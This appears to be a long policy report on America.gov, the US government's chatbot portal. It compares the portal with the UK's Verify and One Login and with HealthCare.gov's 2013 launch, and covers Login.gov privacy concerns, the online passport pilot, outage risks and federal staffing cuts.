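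Departments kept their own sign-in systems for several reasons. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, already had Government Gateway, which dates from 2001 and also serves businesses and accountants, while Verify was built for individuals. Departments also had to match the verified name, birth date and address with their own records, and a small difference could deny access to someone with a verified identity. At least 11 of the 19 services that used Verify offered another way to sign in.

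GDS could not break the resulting cycle. Departments saw little reason to drop their own systems while so many people failed Verify, and people saw little reason to join while so few services required it. Making Verify compulsory would arguably have given it the users it lacked, but it would also have forced more people through a check that about half of them failed.

The British government announced in 2018 that it would stop funding Verify. It extended the funding when the pandemic brought a surge of Universal Credit claims, and closed the service in 2023. The US government has now chosen to require agencies to use Login.gov, a requirement that Verify lacked. Vought's exceptions let agencies keep other systems where Login.gov fails their users, which protects those users but could also leave the separate accounts in place.

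### GOV.UK One Login

GDS had begun building a replacement, GOV.UK One Login, before Verify closed. People have a single government account instead of choosing a company. GDS runs the identity checks itself, with help from suppliers.

One Login also separates signing in from proving identity, which Verify had combined. A person can open an account with an email address, a password and a security code, and prove their identity later if a service requires it. Someone who fails the identity check can still use their account for services that don't require one. Many people can prove their identity with a phone app that reads the chip in their passport and matches their face. Others can answer questions on a website or take their ID to a post office.

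The government also changed the law in 2023 to let departments share more data for identity checks. One Login can therefore use official records about people on whom credit companies hold little data. A government service now also holds or handles information that Verify was designed to keep separate.

By late 2025 more than 12 million people had used One Login, over three times Verify's 2019 total, and it worked with over 100 services. Company directors have had to verify their identities since November 2025, usually through One Login, and HMRC has committed to moving its users from Government Gateway to One Login. The health service in England still has its own login.

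One Login has also had security problems. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported on a whistleblower's warnings about weak protections and on a test in which security specialists got into its systems without setting off an alarm. That year One Login also temporarily lost its certificate under the government's own rules for digital identity services, after a supplier let its own lapse. Neither report showed that criminals had stolen users' data.

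The GOV.UK app launched with One Login as its sign-in, and GDS later added GOV.UK Chat to it. Most people who ask the British chatbot about tax or benefits have therefore already signed in to an account, even if GDS keeps the conversations separate. America.gov, by contrast, started with a chatbot that needs no account.

### America.gov's privacy promises

At the launch, Gebbia called the site “private by design”. According to Bureaucracy Times, he also said that people did not have to log in and that the platform did not track them. Trump's order, signed the same day, describes a site “through which an individual may sign in” and makes Login.gov its authentication service.

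The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different stages. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov* (2026) reports that Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, described Login.gov as one of the biggest parts of the site's second phase. Someone looking for Medicare or Social Security would go to America.gov, sign in through Login.gov and see the services available to them. The launch promises therefore don't reliably indicate what will happen after sign-in.

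| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People don't need an account | Asking questions | Which services will require sign-in |
| The site uses no web tracking and saves no conversations | The question box at launch | Whether this will still apply to people who have signed in |
| AI providers do not retain prompts or responses | Google and Musk's AI business | What GSA and its other contractors keep |
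| Unified access will not create a centralized federal system of records about the American people | A pool of agencies' files | Login.gov's own records, including its logs |

Users can reveal who they are even without an account. For example, an uploaded letter from the Internal Revenue Service probably includes the user's name and address. Under the site's privacy notice, people should share only what is needed.

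The site's two-hour cache stores each question only as a hash, but the stored response can repeat private facts from the question. A plain hash also protects unusual questions better than common ones. Anyone who had the stored hashes could compute the hash of "How do I apply for asylum?" and look for a match. If they found one, they would learn that somebody had asked the question, but not who. GSA can make such guessing much harder by adding a secret key to the hash calculation, and it may already do so.

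The order's promise about a central "system of records" uses a term from the Privacy Act of 1974, which means a group of records about people that an agency retrieves by name, number or another personal identifier. Login.gov is such a system. GSA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) says it authenticates users and verifies their identities before they reach participating websites. The order presumably means that agencies will keep their own files, such as SSA's benefit files and the State Department's passport files. It can't sensibly mean that no central records about users will exist.

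That promise is still valuable, because a single database of everyone's benefits, taxes and health would be dangerous to lose. But one account could give access to files in several agencies, and its logs could show which agencies a person uses, even if each agency keeps its files to itself. Bureaucracy Times points out that the order does not specify what logs the shared account will create.

### What a name adds to a question

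Suppose a woman who has not signed in asks America.gov, “My husband stayed after his visa ran out. Can I still get food stamps for our children?” The question shows that someone in the country is married to a man without legal status, but not who, so on its own it would be of little use to an immigration officer.

If she has signed in to Login.gov, the record of her sign-in might contain her name, address, birth date and Social Security number, and show that she opened America.gov at 9:14 on Tuesday evening. Millions of people could have a similar record, and someone reading hers would learn nothing about her husband.

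Together, the two records show that a named woman, whose address is probably also known, has a husband who has overstayed his visa. He has never used the site or agreed to anything. She may not have realized she was reporting him, since she only wanted to know whether her children could get food.

Someone could make this connection even if her question isn't stored under her name. If the chatbot keeps the time and approximate location of a question, and Login.gov keeps the time and internet address of a sign-in, someone with access to both logs could match them. The danger therefore depends partly on whether the logs are detailed enough to match and who may see them.

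A search on an ordinary government website can also be private, but people usually type only a few words. A chatbot gives better answers to people who describe their circumstances, but those details make the conversation more sensitive. People who fear that the site knows who they are may leave the details out and get worse answers.

GSA could avoid most of this problem by keeping the question box separate from the account. The woman would ask her question without signing in. If she then decided to apply, the site would open a new, signed-in session, show her the facts the form required, and pass on only those. Verify's hub used a similar separation to keep companies from learning which services people used. The drawback is that she might have to enter a few details again.

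### Privacy critics and the government's case

Much of the criticism concerns Login.gov itself, which critics distrusted before America.gov existed. Nevins (2025), in the *New York University Law Review*, accuses its designers of “unscrupulous design judgments with dangerous consequences”. Nevins also considers the Privacy Act ineffective in an age of online data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. An agency can comply with the Act while relying on one of these companies to decide whether a person's details are correct.

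The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, objects more specifically to the data that Login.gov shares with outside companies. The data listed in EPIC's *APA Comments* includes Social Security numbers, location and the way a person uses a keyboard and mouse. EPIC wanted GSA to use one carefully audited company for fraud prevention instead of several. Thieves would then have fewer places to steal the data from, but Login.gov would be more vulnerable to one company's mistakes, and fraudsters would have only one set of defenses to learn.

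Agencies can also change how they use people's records after collecting them. GSA published a revised notice for Login.gov on May 13, 2024, and a new permitted use of the data took effect on June 12, the day public comments were due. EPIC (2024) notes that the revision also covered biometric checks and fraud prevention. People who already had accounts were unlikely to see the revised notice.

The administration's other policies make critics less willing to trust promises. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give federal officials prompt access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents this as a way to find waste and fraud, consistent with privacy protections. Later that year, the federal Medicaid agency gave immigration authorities information about people enrolled in Medicaid, so the woman in the example would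 have good reason to wonder who might see her question.

A 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz raised similar worries about AI.gov, an earlier project, and cited reports that the Department of Government Efficiency was building a single central database. America.gov's order explicitly rejects a centralized system, which is better than not addressing the issue, but that commitment lasts only while the order is in force.

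The government still has a strong case for one account. People now need different passwords for different agencies, sometimes within the same agency, and each agency may check their identity again. Nearly two-thirds of surveyed Americans found it a hassle to give agencies the same information repeatedly, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). With Login.gov, the retired man could prove his identity once for SSA, Medicare and Veterans Affairs, and taxpayers would fund fewer checks.

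A shared service can also improve security. People who have many passwords tend to reuse them, and a small agency may not be able to afford a good anti-fraud team. Login.gov can detect the same suspicious phone or device at several agencies and alert all of them. GSA also designed it to encrypt users' personal details and share them with an agency only with the user's consent.

The amount that a better identity check would save by preventing fraud is uncertain. The roadmap cites an estimate that the federal government loses $233 billion to $521 billion to fraud each year. That total includes fraud by contractors who overcharge and people who lie about their income under their own names, which a better identity check would not stop. Any savings also have to be weighed against new risks, because a thief who takes over one account could use it at several agencies, and a user who loses access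 could be shut out of all of them.

GSA could address some of the critics' concerns and still keep the single account. It could delete sign-in logs quickly, store them separately from users' questions and publish how often other agencies or the police ask for them. If GSA keeps signed-in conversations and looks them up by account, they will become a system of records under the Privacy Act, and GSA will have to publish a notice in the Federal Register describing what it keeps, for how long and who may see it.

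## From answering questions to completing applications

America.gov could not accept applications when it launched, but the State Department has since announced a pilot of the first one, for passports. HealthCare.gov and GOV.UK both tried to take applications years ago, and most of their trouble came from systems the public never saw.

### The steps of an online application

An application that someone can finish in one place goes through roughly these steps:

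1. The site collects the applicant's facts, documents and fee.
2. It checks whether the person is eligible and has chosen the right form.
3. It passes the application to the agency's back end in a format the agency's systems accept.
4. Staff or software at the agency decide.
5. The agency reports progress and the result to the site.
6. The applicant can correct a mistake or appeal against a refusal.

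A language model can help most with collecting facts. A practitioner interviewed in TechInformed's *How governments are using chatbots* argues that a form makes people translate their situation into the government's categories, while software does this for them in a conversation. In the practitioner's experience, this difference often determines whether someone finishes or gives up.

The translation can also go wrong. If a man writes that he and his wife “split up last spring”, a model might fill in “divorced” when they are only separated, and he might then sign a false statement. A site that uses a model this way should show people the completed form and make them confirm each answer before they sign.

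The later steps depend much less on the chatbot. An agency needs software that can receive the application, staff to review it and a way to update the applicant. If the agency's system accepts only paper, a portal can at most produce a filled-in form to print.

### A name change after marriage

Gebbia's example is a name change after marriage. A woman who takes her husband's surname usually has to deal with at least five offices, even though the change sounds like one request.

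| Office | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| County or city clerk | Issues the certified marriage certificate | Local government, under state law |
| Social Security Administration (SSA) | Changes the name on her record and sends a new card | Federal government |
| State motor vehicle office | Issues a new driver's license | State government |
| State Department | Issues a new passport | Federal government |
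| Election office | Updates her voter registration | State or local government |

America.gov could collect her old name, new name and wedding date once and reuse them for both federal agencies. The marriage certificate would be harder to handle. Agencies generally want an original or a certified copy because anyone can alter a scan. To accept her request entirely online, they would need to check the marriage against county or state records, which are kept by offices outside the president's authority.

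Determining eligibility also takes some work. If she and her husband invented a new surname together, some states would require a court order as well as the marriage certificate.

The order of the steps also matters. State motor vehicle offices normally compare a driver's details with SSA's records, so she should change her name with SSA first. If America.gov sent all her requests at once, the motor vehicle office might reject hers because SSA had not yet updated its records.

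SSA and the State Department would then decide separately. America.gov would have to show her both results, and it would be wrong to tell her that her name change was "complete" if she still had to visit the motor vehicle office. If the clerk had misspelled her name on the certificate, no federal agency could correct it. She would have to go back to the county and then restart the other requests.

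America.gov could still save her time by handling the two federal requests and listing the rest accurately and in the right order. That is less than Gebbia's example suggests, but it would be a real improvement on learning at the counter what else she needs.

### HealthCare.gov in October 2013

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, people in 36 states were to use HealthCare.gov to compare health insurance plans, find out whether the government would pay part of the cost, and enroll. The site connected to many back-end systems, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, opened it to everyone at once on October 1, 2013.

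To tell a family what they would pay, the site had to create an account, verify identity, check income and citizenship with other federal agencies through a shared data hub, and calculate the subsidy. It then had to send the enrollment to a private insurer.

Most people got stuck at the first of these tasks. Shortly before the launch, CMS had decided to make visitors open an account before they could browse plans, so even people who only wanted to look had to use the part of the system least able to handle the traffic. A House committee later published internal notes that recorded six enrollments on the first day.

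| Date | People who had chosen a plan through HealthCare.gov |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2013 | 6 |
| October 2 | 248 |
| November 2 | About 27,000 |
| November 30 | About 137,000 |
| December 28 | About 1.2 million |
| April 19, 2014 | About 5.4 million |

Together with the marketplaces that some states ran themselves, the first month produced about 106,000 enrollments. The administration's internal target had been nearly 500,000.

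CMS later estimated that about one in four of the enrollment records it sent to insurers in October and November contained an error, so a person could reach the last page, see a confirmation and still have no insurance. The government had also not finished the software staff needed to process appeals. The Washington Post reported that by early February 2014, about 22,000 people had appealed mistakes such as a wrong subsidy, and their forms were sitting in a processing center.

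In a long study of the project published in 2016, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services put more weight on management than on the heavy traffic that officials first blamed. A site that had been ready would have slowed down under that traffic or put people in a queue. Policy staff and technical staff at CMS worked in separate parts of the agency, dozens of contracts covered different pieces, and nobody had clear charge of the whole. CMS took on the job of fitting the pieces together itself, though it had little experience doing so.

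Late decisions made this worse. CMS was still changing requirements in 2013, and contractors told Congress that end-to-end testing, in which a test application goes through every connected system, began only in the last two weeks before the launch. They would have preferred months of testing. In one test shortly before the launch, the site failed with a few hundred simulated users.

President Obama brought in Jeffrey Zients, a former acting budget director, to lead the repair, and CMS made one of its contractors, QSSI, responsible for coordinating the others. Engineers from outside the government joined them, some from Google and other technology companies. The team set up monitoring so that staff could finally see which part was failing, and worked through a ranked list of faults in daily meetings.

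By December 1, the team had made more than 400 fixes. The site was available about 95% of the time, up from 43% at the start of November, and could serve 50,000 people at once. HealthCare.gov's failure led Obama to create the U.S. Digital Service in 2014 to give other agencies similar help. In 2025, Trump turned it into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, where Coristine, the lead engineer of America.gov, came from.

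### GOV.UK's 25 priority services

In January 2013 the British government set itself the narrower goal of rebuilding 25 heavily used services, which it called exemplars, in 400 working days. They included voter registration, Carer's Allowance and prison visit bookings. By the end of March 2015, 20 of the 25 were open to the public, though some were still test versions.

The program missed five of its 25 deadlines, a respectable result for government technology. A 2017 National Audit Office report on digital transformation found that the program had improved how people used services online but had often left the old systems underneath in place. If staff still have to copy the contents of a web form into a twenty-year-old database, making the form clearer does not shorten the wait.

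Voter registration, which opened online in June 2014, shows both the benefit and the limit of online applications. People could apply in a few minutes without paper, but their applications then went to hundreds of local registration officers, each with their own list of voters. People could not check on the website whether they were already registered, so many applied again to be safe. Before elections, local staff had to sort through large numbers of duplicates. Reporting status, the fifth step, would have spared them much of that work.

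Another exemplar, for farm subsidies, went badly. Farmers had to mark their land on digital maps, and the mapping page did not work reliably with the system that stored the data. In March 2015, with the deadline approaching, the Rural Payments Agency abandoned the online maps and returned to paper. That December it paid only 38% of farmers on the first possible day, compared with over 90% in earlier years.

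A lasting power of attorney lets someone make decisions for a relative who can no longer do so. People could fill in the form online, but they had to print it because the statute required them to sign by hand. Some of the applications intended for America.gov will also need changes to regulations before engineers can finish them.

### Passports through America.gov

Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the passport as his example at the launch of America.gov. First-time applicants had to appear in person at a post office or other acceptance facility. IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026) quotes him as promising “no appointment, no line”, and no “drugstore hostage photo”.

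Officials have given several start dates. Rubio promised online applications in 2027. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio later said in an interview that the first ones would open in December 2026 and nearly everyone could use them before 2028, FedScoop reported. The State Department then announced an earlier start, with a pilot running from November 16, 2026, to November 20, 2027. Dille (2026) also reported in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants* that people would reach the pilot through America.gov. As of early December, there appears to be no published confirmation that the pilot opened on time and no published count of applicants.

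Sanchez (2026) describes the process most fully, in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*. An applicant answers questions on America.gov to see whether they qualify, goes to Login.gov for an identity check that includes a face scan, then returns to America.gov to add details and upload a photograph. Finally, they record a video swearing that the information is true.

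The table compares this with the paper process, using the Commerce Department's *Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) for what staff do at the counter.

| Task | In person | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | Staff record the details of a physical ID | Login.gov checks the ID, face, Social Security number and address |
| Check the photograph | Staff inspect it and attach it with four staples | Applicant uploads it |
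| Check citizenship | Staff examine a birth or naturalization certificate | Department staff review the evidence submitted |
| Take the oath | Applicant swears in front of staff | A passport agent reviews the video |
| Decide | State Department | State Department |

The pilot moves the work of the person at the counter to other people and software, so the State Department still charges its $35 execution fee on top of the $130 for a passport book. Applicants may be surprised that the fee is unchanged, since Rubio had promised “no middleman that you're paying”.

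Bati said that neither the studio nor the chatbot would be “adjudicating passports”. She described America.gov as a doorway to a back end that the State Department hosts. This division is sensible because a chatbot's mistake about eligibility might waste an applicant's time but shouldn't produce a passport for someone who has no right to one. It also means America.gov can't speed up a decision if the department is short of staff.

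The department was cautious in choosing the first applicants. They are adults who either prove their citizenship with a naturalization certificate from US Citizenship and Immigration Services or have held a passport before but can't use the renewal form. In both cases the federal government already holds a record of the person's citizenship, which is probably why the department chose them.

Most first-time applicants instead rely on birth certificates, which states and localities issue. Sanchez reports that people with birth certificates will join in a later phase, along with applicants abroad. The State Department (2025) estimates that about 12.7 million people use the first-passport form each year. Roughly 800,000 people were naturalized in fiscal 2024, so even if all of them applied through the pilot, they would make up only about 6% of that total. Bati's goal for the end of 2027 therefore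 depends on whether the department can check birth certificates without seeing the paper documents. The department's *Apply for Your Adult Passport* currently rules out mobile and electronic birth certificates.

Online passport renewal is a rough guide to how long this might take. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Bureau of Consular Affairs, Department of State*, it began in February 2022 as a pilot for federal employees and contractors. The State Department paused a later public trial in 2023, restarted with limited numbers in 2024 and opened the service fully that September, more than two and a half years after the first pilot. In Afar's *A new online passport renewal program is being beta tested*, a department spokesperson defended the gradual approach as standard practice, which seems right after HealthCare.gov's troubled launch. But renewal was the easier problem, because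 every applicant already had a passport, so a thirteen-month timeline for most first-time applicants looks optimistic.

Gebbia introduced the idea with the example of a newly married woman, who does not seem to benefit yet. If she has an adult passport and a marriage certificate, she can normally renew by mail, so the pilot does not cover her. Afar reports that the earlier online renewal trial excluded name changes, and the full service kept that rule. In August 2026 the State Department proposed to widen online applications, for example by letting people apply with more than a year left on their passports. Unless the department also allows name changes online, she will still have to apply on paper.

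Each new phase will also make official pages out of date. In August 2026, USA.gov's *Apply for a new adult passport* said that applying for a new passport “cannot be done online or by mail”, which was true then. If an old page still carries this advice when the pilot is running, the chatbot could turn away someone entitled to apply through the site they are using.

### Other connections and the measure of success

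Few other connections are public. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) plans to link its chatbot for federal workforce data to America.gov. According to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026), a user can ask, for example, how many people the government hired last year, and an OpenAI model turns the question into a database query, runs it and writes a short description of the result.

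The OPM chatbot shows users the exact query behind each answer, so someone who knows the query language can check it. America.gov would do well to keep this feature when it connects answering questions with completing applications. The chatbot can't yet combine tables of data, and Bernhard Kluger, a former OPM official, pointed out that it could not answer a question about how many probationary employees the government dismissed in 2025. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants people to “try to break it” and says the unanswered questions show his team what to improve.

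This connection would add information to America.gov, but it would not let people complete applications. Medicare may be a better test of that. FedScoop reported that Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, gave a demonstration at the launch, but there seems to be no published start date for Medicare services on the site.

*Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026) quotes GSA's administrator, Ed Forst, calling America.gov his “moonshot” and saying that if the government gets it right, “more people will do more with the government”. After the launch, public sector technologists set a stricter test, telling FedScoop that the site would have to make services easier to use, and do so securely, and that the chatbot alone did not yet do that. Bati seemed to accept this test when she said the greatest sign of success would be the hours saved for Americans at home.

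Hours are a reasonable measure if someone counts them properly. The State Department estimates that the first-passport form takes 85 minutes, or about 17.9 million hours a year for all applicants. If the online version saved each person half an hour, the public would gain more than six million hours. An estimate like that could look excellent, however, while thousands of people gave up at the identity check or waited longer for a decision. GSA should also publish:

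- the share of people who start an application and finish it
- the time from submission to a decision
- the share of applications that agencies return because something is missing
- the number of people who start online and then have to phone or visit an office

HealthCare.gov had a huge number of visitors in its first week. For six weeks, the administration declined to release figures for finished applications, which would have immediately shown the public the problem.

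### One outage for everyone

Separate agency websites are inconvenient, but they rarely all fail together. If people can apply only through one site, a fault there stops everyone. Back-end systems that several sites share create the same risk. On October 27, 2013, a network failure at a contractor's data center took down HealthCare.gov's data hub and halted online enrollment in all 50 states, including states whose own websites were working.

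A chain of systems is also less reliable than any one of them. Suppose an online passport application needs America.gov, Login.gov, a citizenship record and the State Department's system, and that each works 99.5% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four work together this often:

0.995^4 = 0.980, or 98%

At these assumed rates, the application would be unavailable for about 14 hours in a 30-day month, compared with under four hours for each system alone. A service can reduce the disruption by saving a half-finished form and sending it on when the unavailable system is working again.

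The timing of an outage may matter more than its length. Britain's voter registration site crashed on the evening of June 7, 2016, less than two hours before the deadline to register for the referendum on leaving the European Union. The government had to change the law to give people two more days. A US agency can sometimes extend deadlines it set itself, but Congress sets many others.

The Washington Post reported that SSA's website crashed four times in ten days in March 2025. The agency replied that the disruptions were brief, averaging about 20 minutes. These accounts may both be right, but someone at home can tolerate a 20-minute outage much more easily than someone using a library computer.

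If America.gov applies a rule incorrectly when it sorts people into forms, it could send everyone in the same position to the wrong form until someone notices, whereas a wrong fee on one agency's page misleads only that agency's visitors. A correction would reach everyone just as fast as the error. This is the main advantage of a central system, but it depends on staff watching for complaints.

Agencies would be wise to keep their own websites open for applications, because this would limit most of these risks. The order makes America.gov the “single point of entry” for covered services online, but it does not appear to require agencies to close their existing application pages.

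### Telephones, offices and staff

Some people can't use the site at all, and others fail partway through. The passport pilot excludes anyone under 18 and anyone who has to submit an affidavit or court order, and it doesn't accept mobile driver's licenses. All of these people need to apply in person. The America.gov order keeps phone, mail and in-person service, but how useful they are depends on staffing and funding.

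Some places are already losing passport counters. In February 2026 the State Department told nonprofit libraries to stop taking passport applications, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). The American Library Association estimated that about 1,400 libraries might be affected. The department replied that federal law clearly prohibits non-governmental organizations from collecting and keeping the fees. That may be correct, but the order leaves some towns without a nearby office while the online alternative is open to only a few people.

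Federal agencies lost about 317,000 employees in 2025 and hired about 68,000, according to OPM. SSA set out to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. It also expanded its use of an AI phone agent that asks callers what they need and tries to answer without involving a person.

SSA reported that average waits on its national line fell from around half an hour to less than ten minutes during 2025, and credited the new phone system. Critics objected that the average counted people who accepted a callback as having waited no time, even if the call came an hour later. Callers also told reporters that the phone agent misunderstood them or gave stock answers to complicated questions. Waits probably did get shorter for people with simple requests, but SSA's published averages do not separate calls in which the software solved the caller's problem from those it only handled.

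The Internal Revenue Service's workforce fell by about a quarter in the first months of 2025, from roughly 102,000 to 76,000, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office inside the agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that better technology, including AI, would make up for the loss. In November 2026, reassigned employees told Government Executive that they did not know what long-term job, if any, they would have at the agency.

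Staff cuts also affect how carefully people can supervise AI. Will has reported that an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture said the cuts made keeping a human in the loop “untenable.” The passport pilot depends on this kind of supervision, because an agent watches each video. If easier applications lead more people to apply, the State Department will need more agents, or each agent will have less time per applicant.

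Veterans Affairs has a more hopeful use for the technology. Will quotes the acting director of the federal fund that helped pay for the department's project to put forms online and in one place, who says it will save veterans more than 2,000 years in total. If that estimate is close, and employees also spend less time on incomplete forms, the department could move some staff to the phones.

A phone line is a useful alternative only if it does not depend on the broken system. In October 2013, people who couldn't use HealthCare.gov called its help line or mailed paper forms, but staff had to enter their details into the same website. Officials wrote in their internal notes, “we are all stuck in the same queue”. America.gov's operators can test for this before the next service opens by switching the site off for an hour and checking whether people can still apply at an agency's counter.
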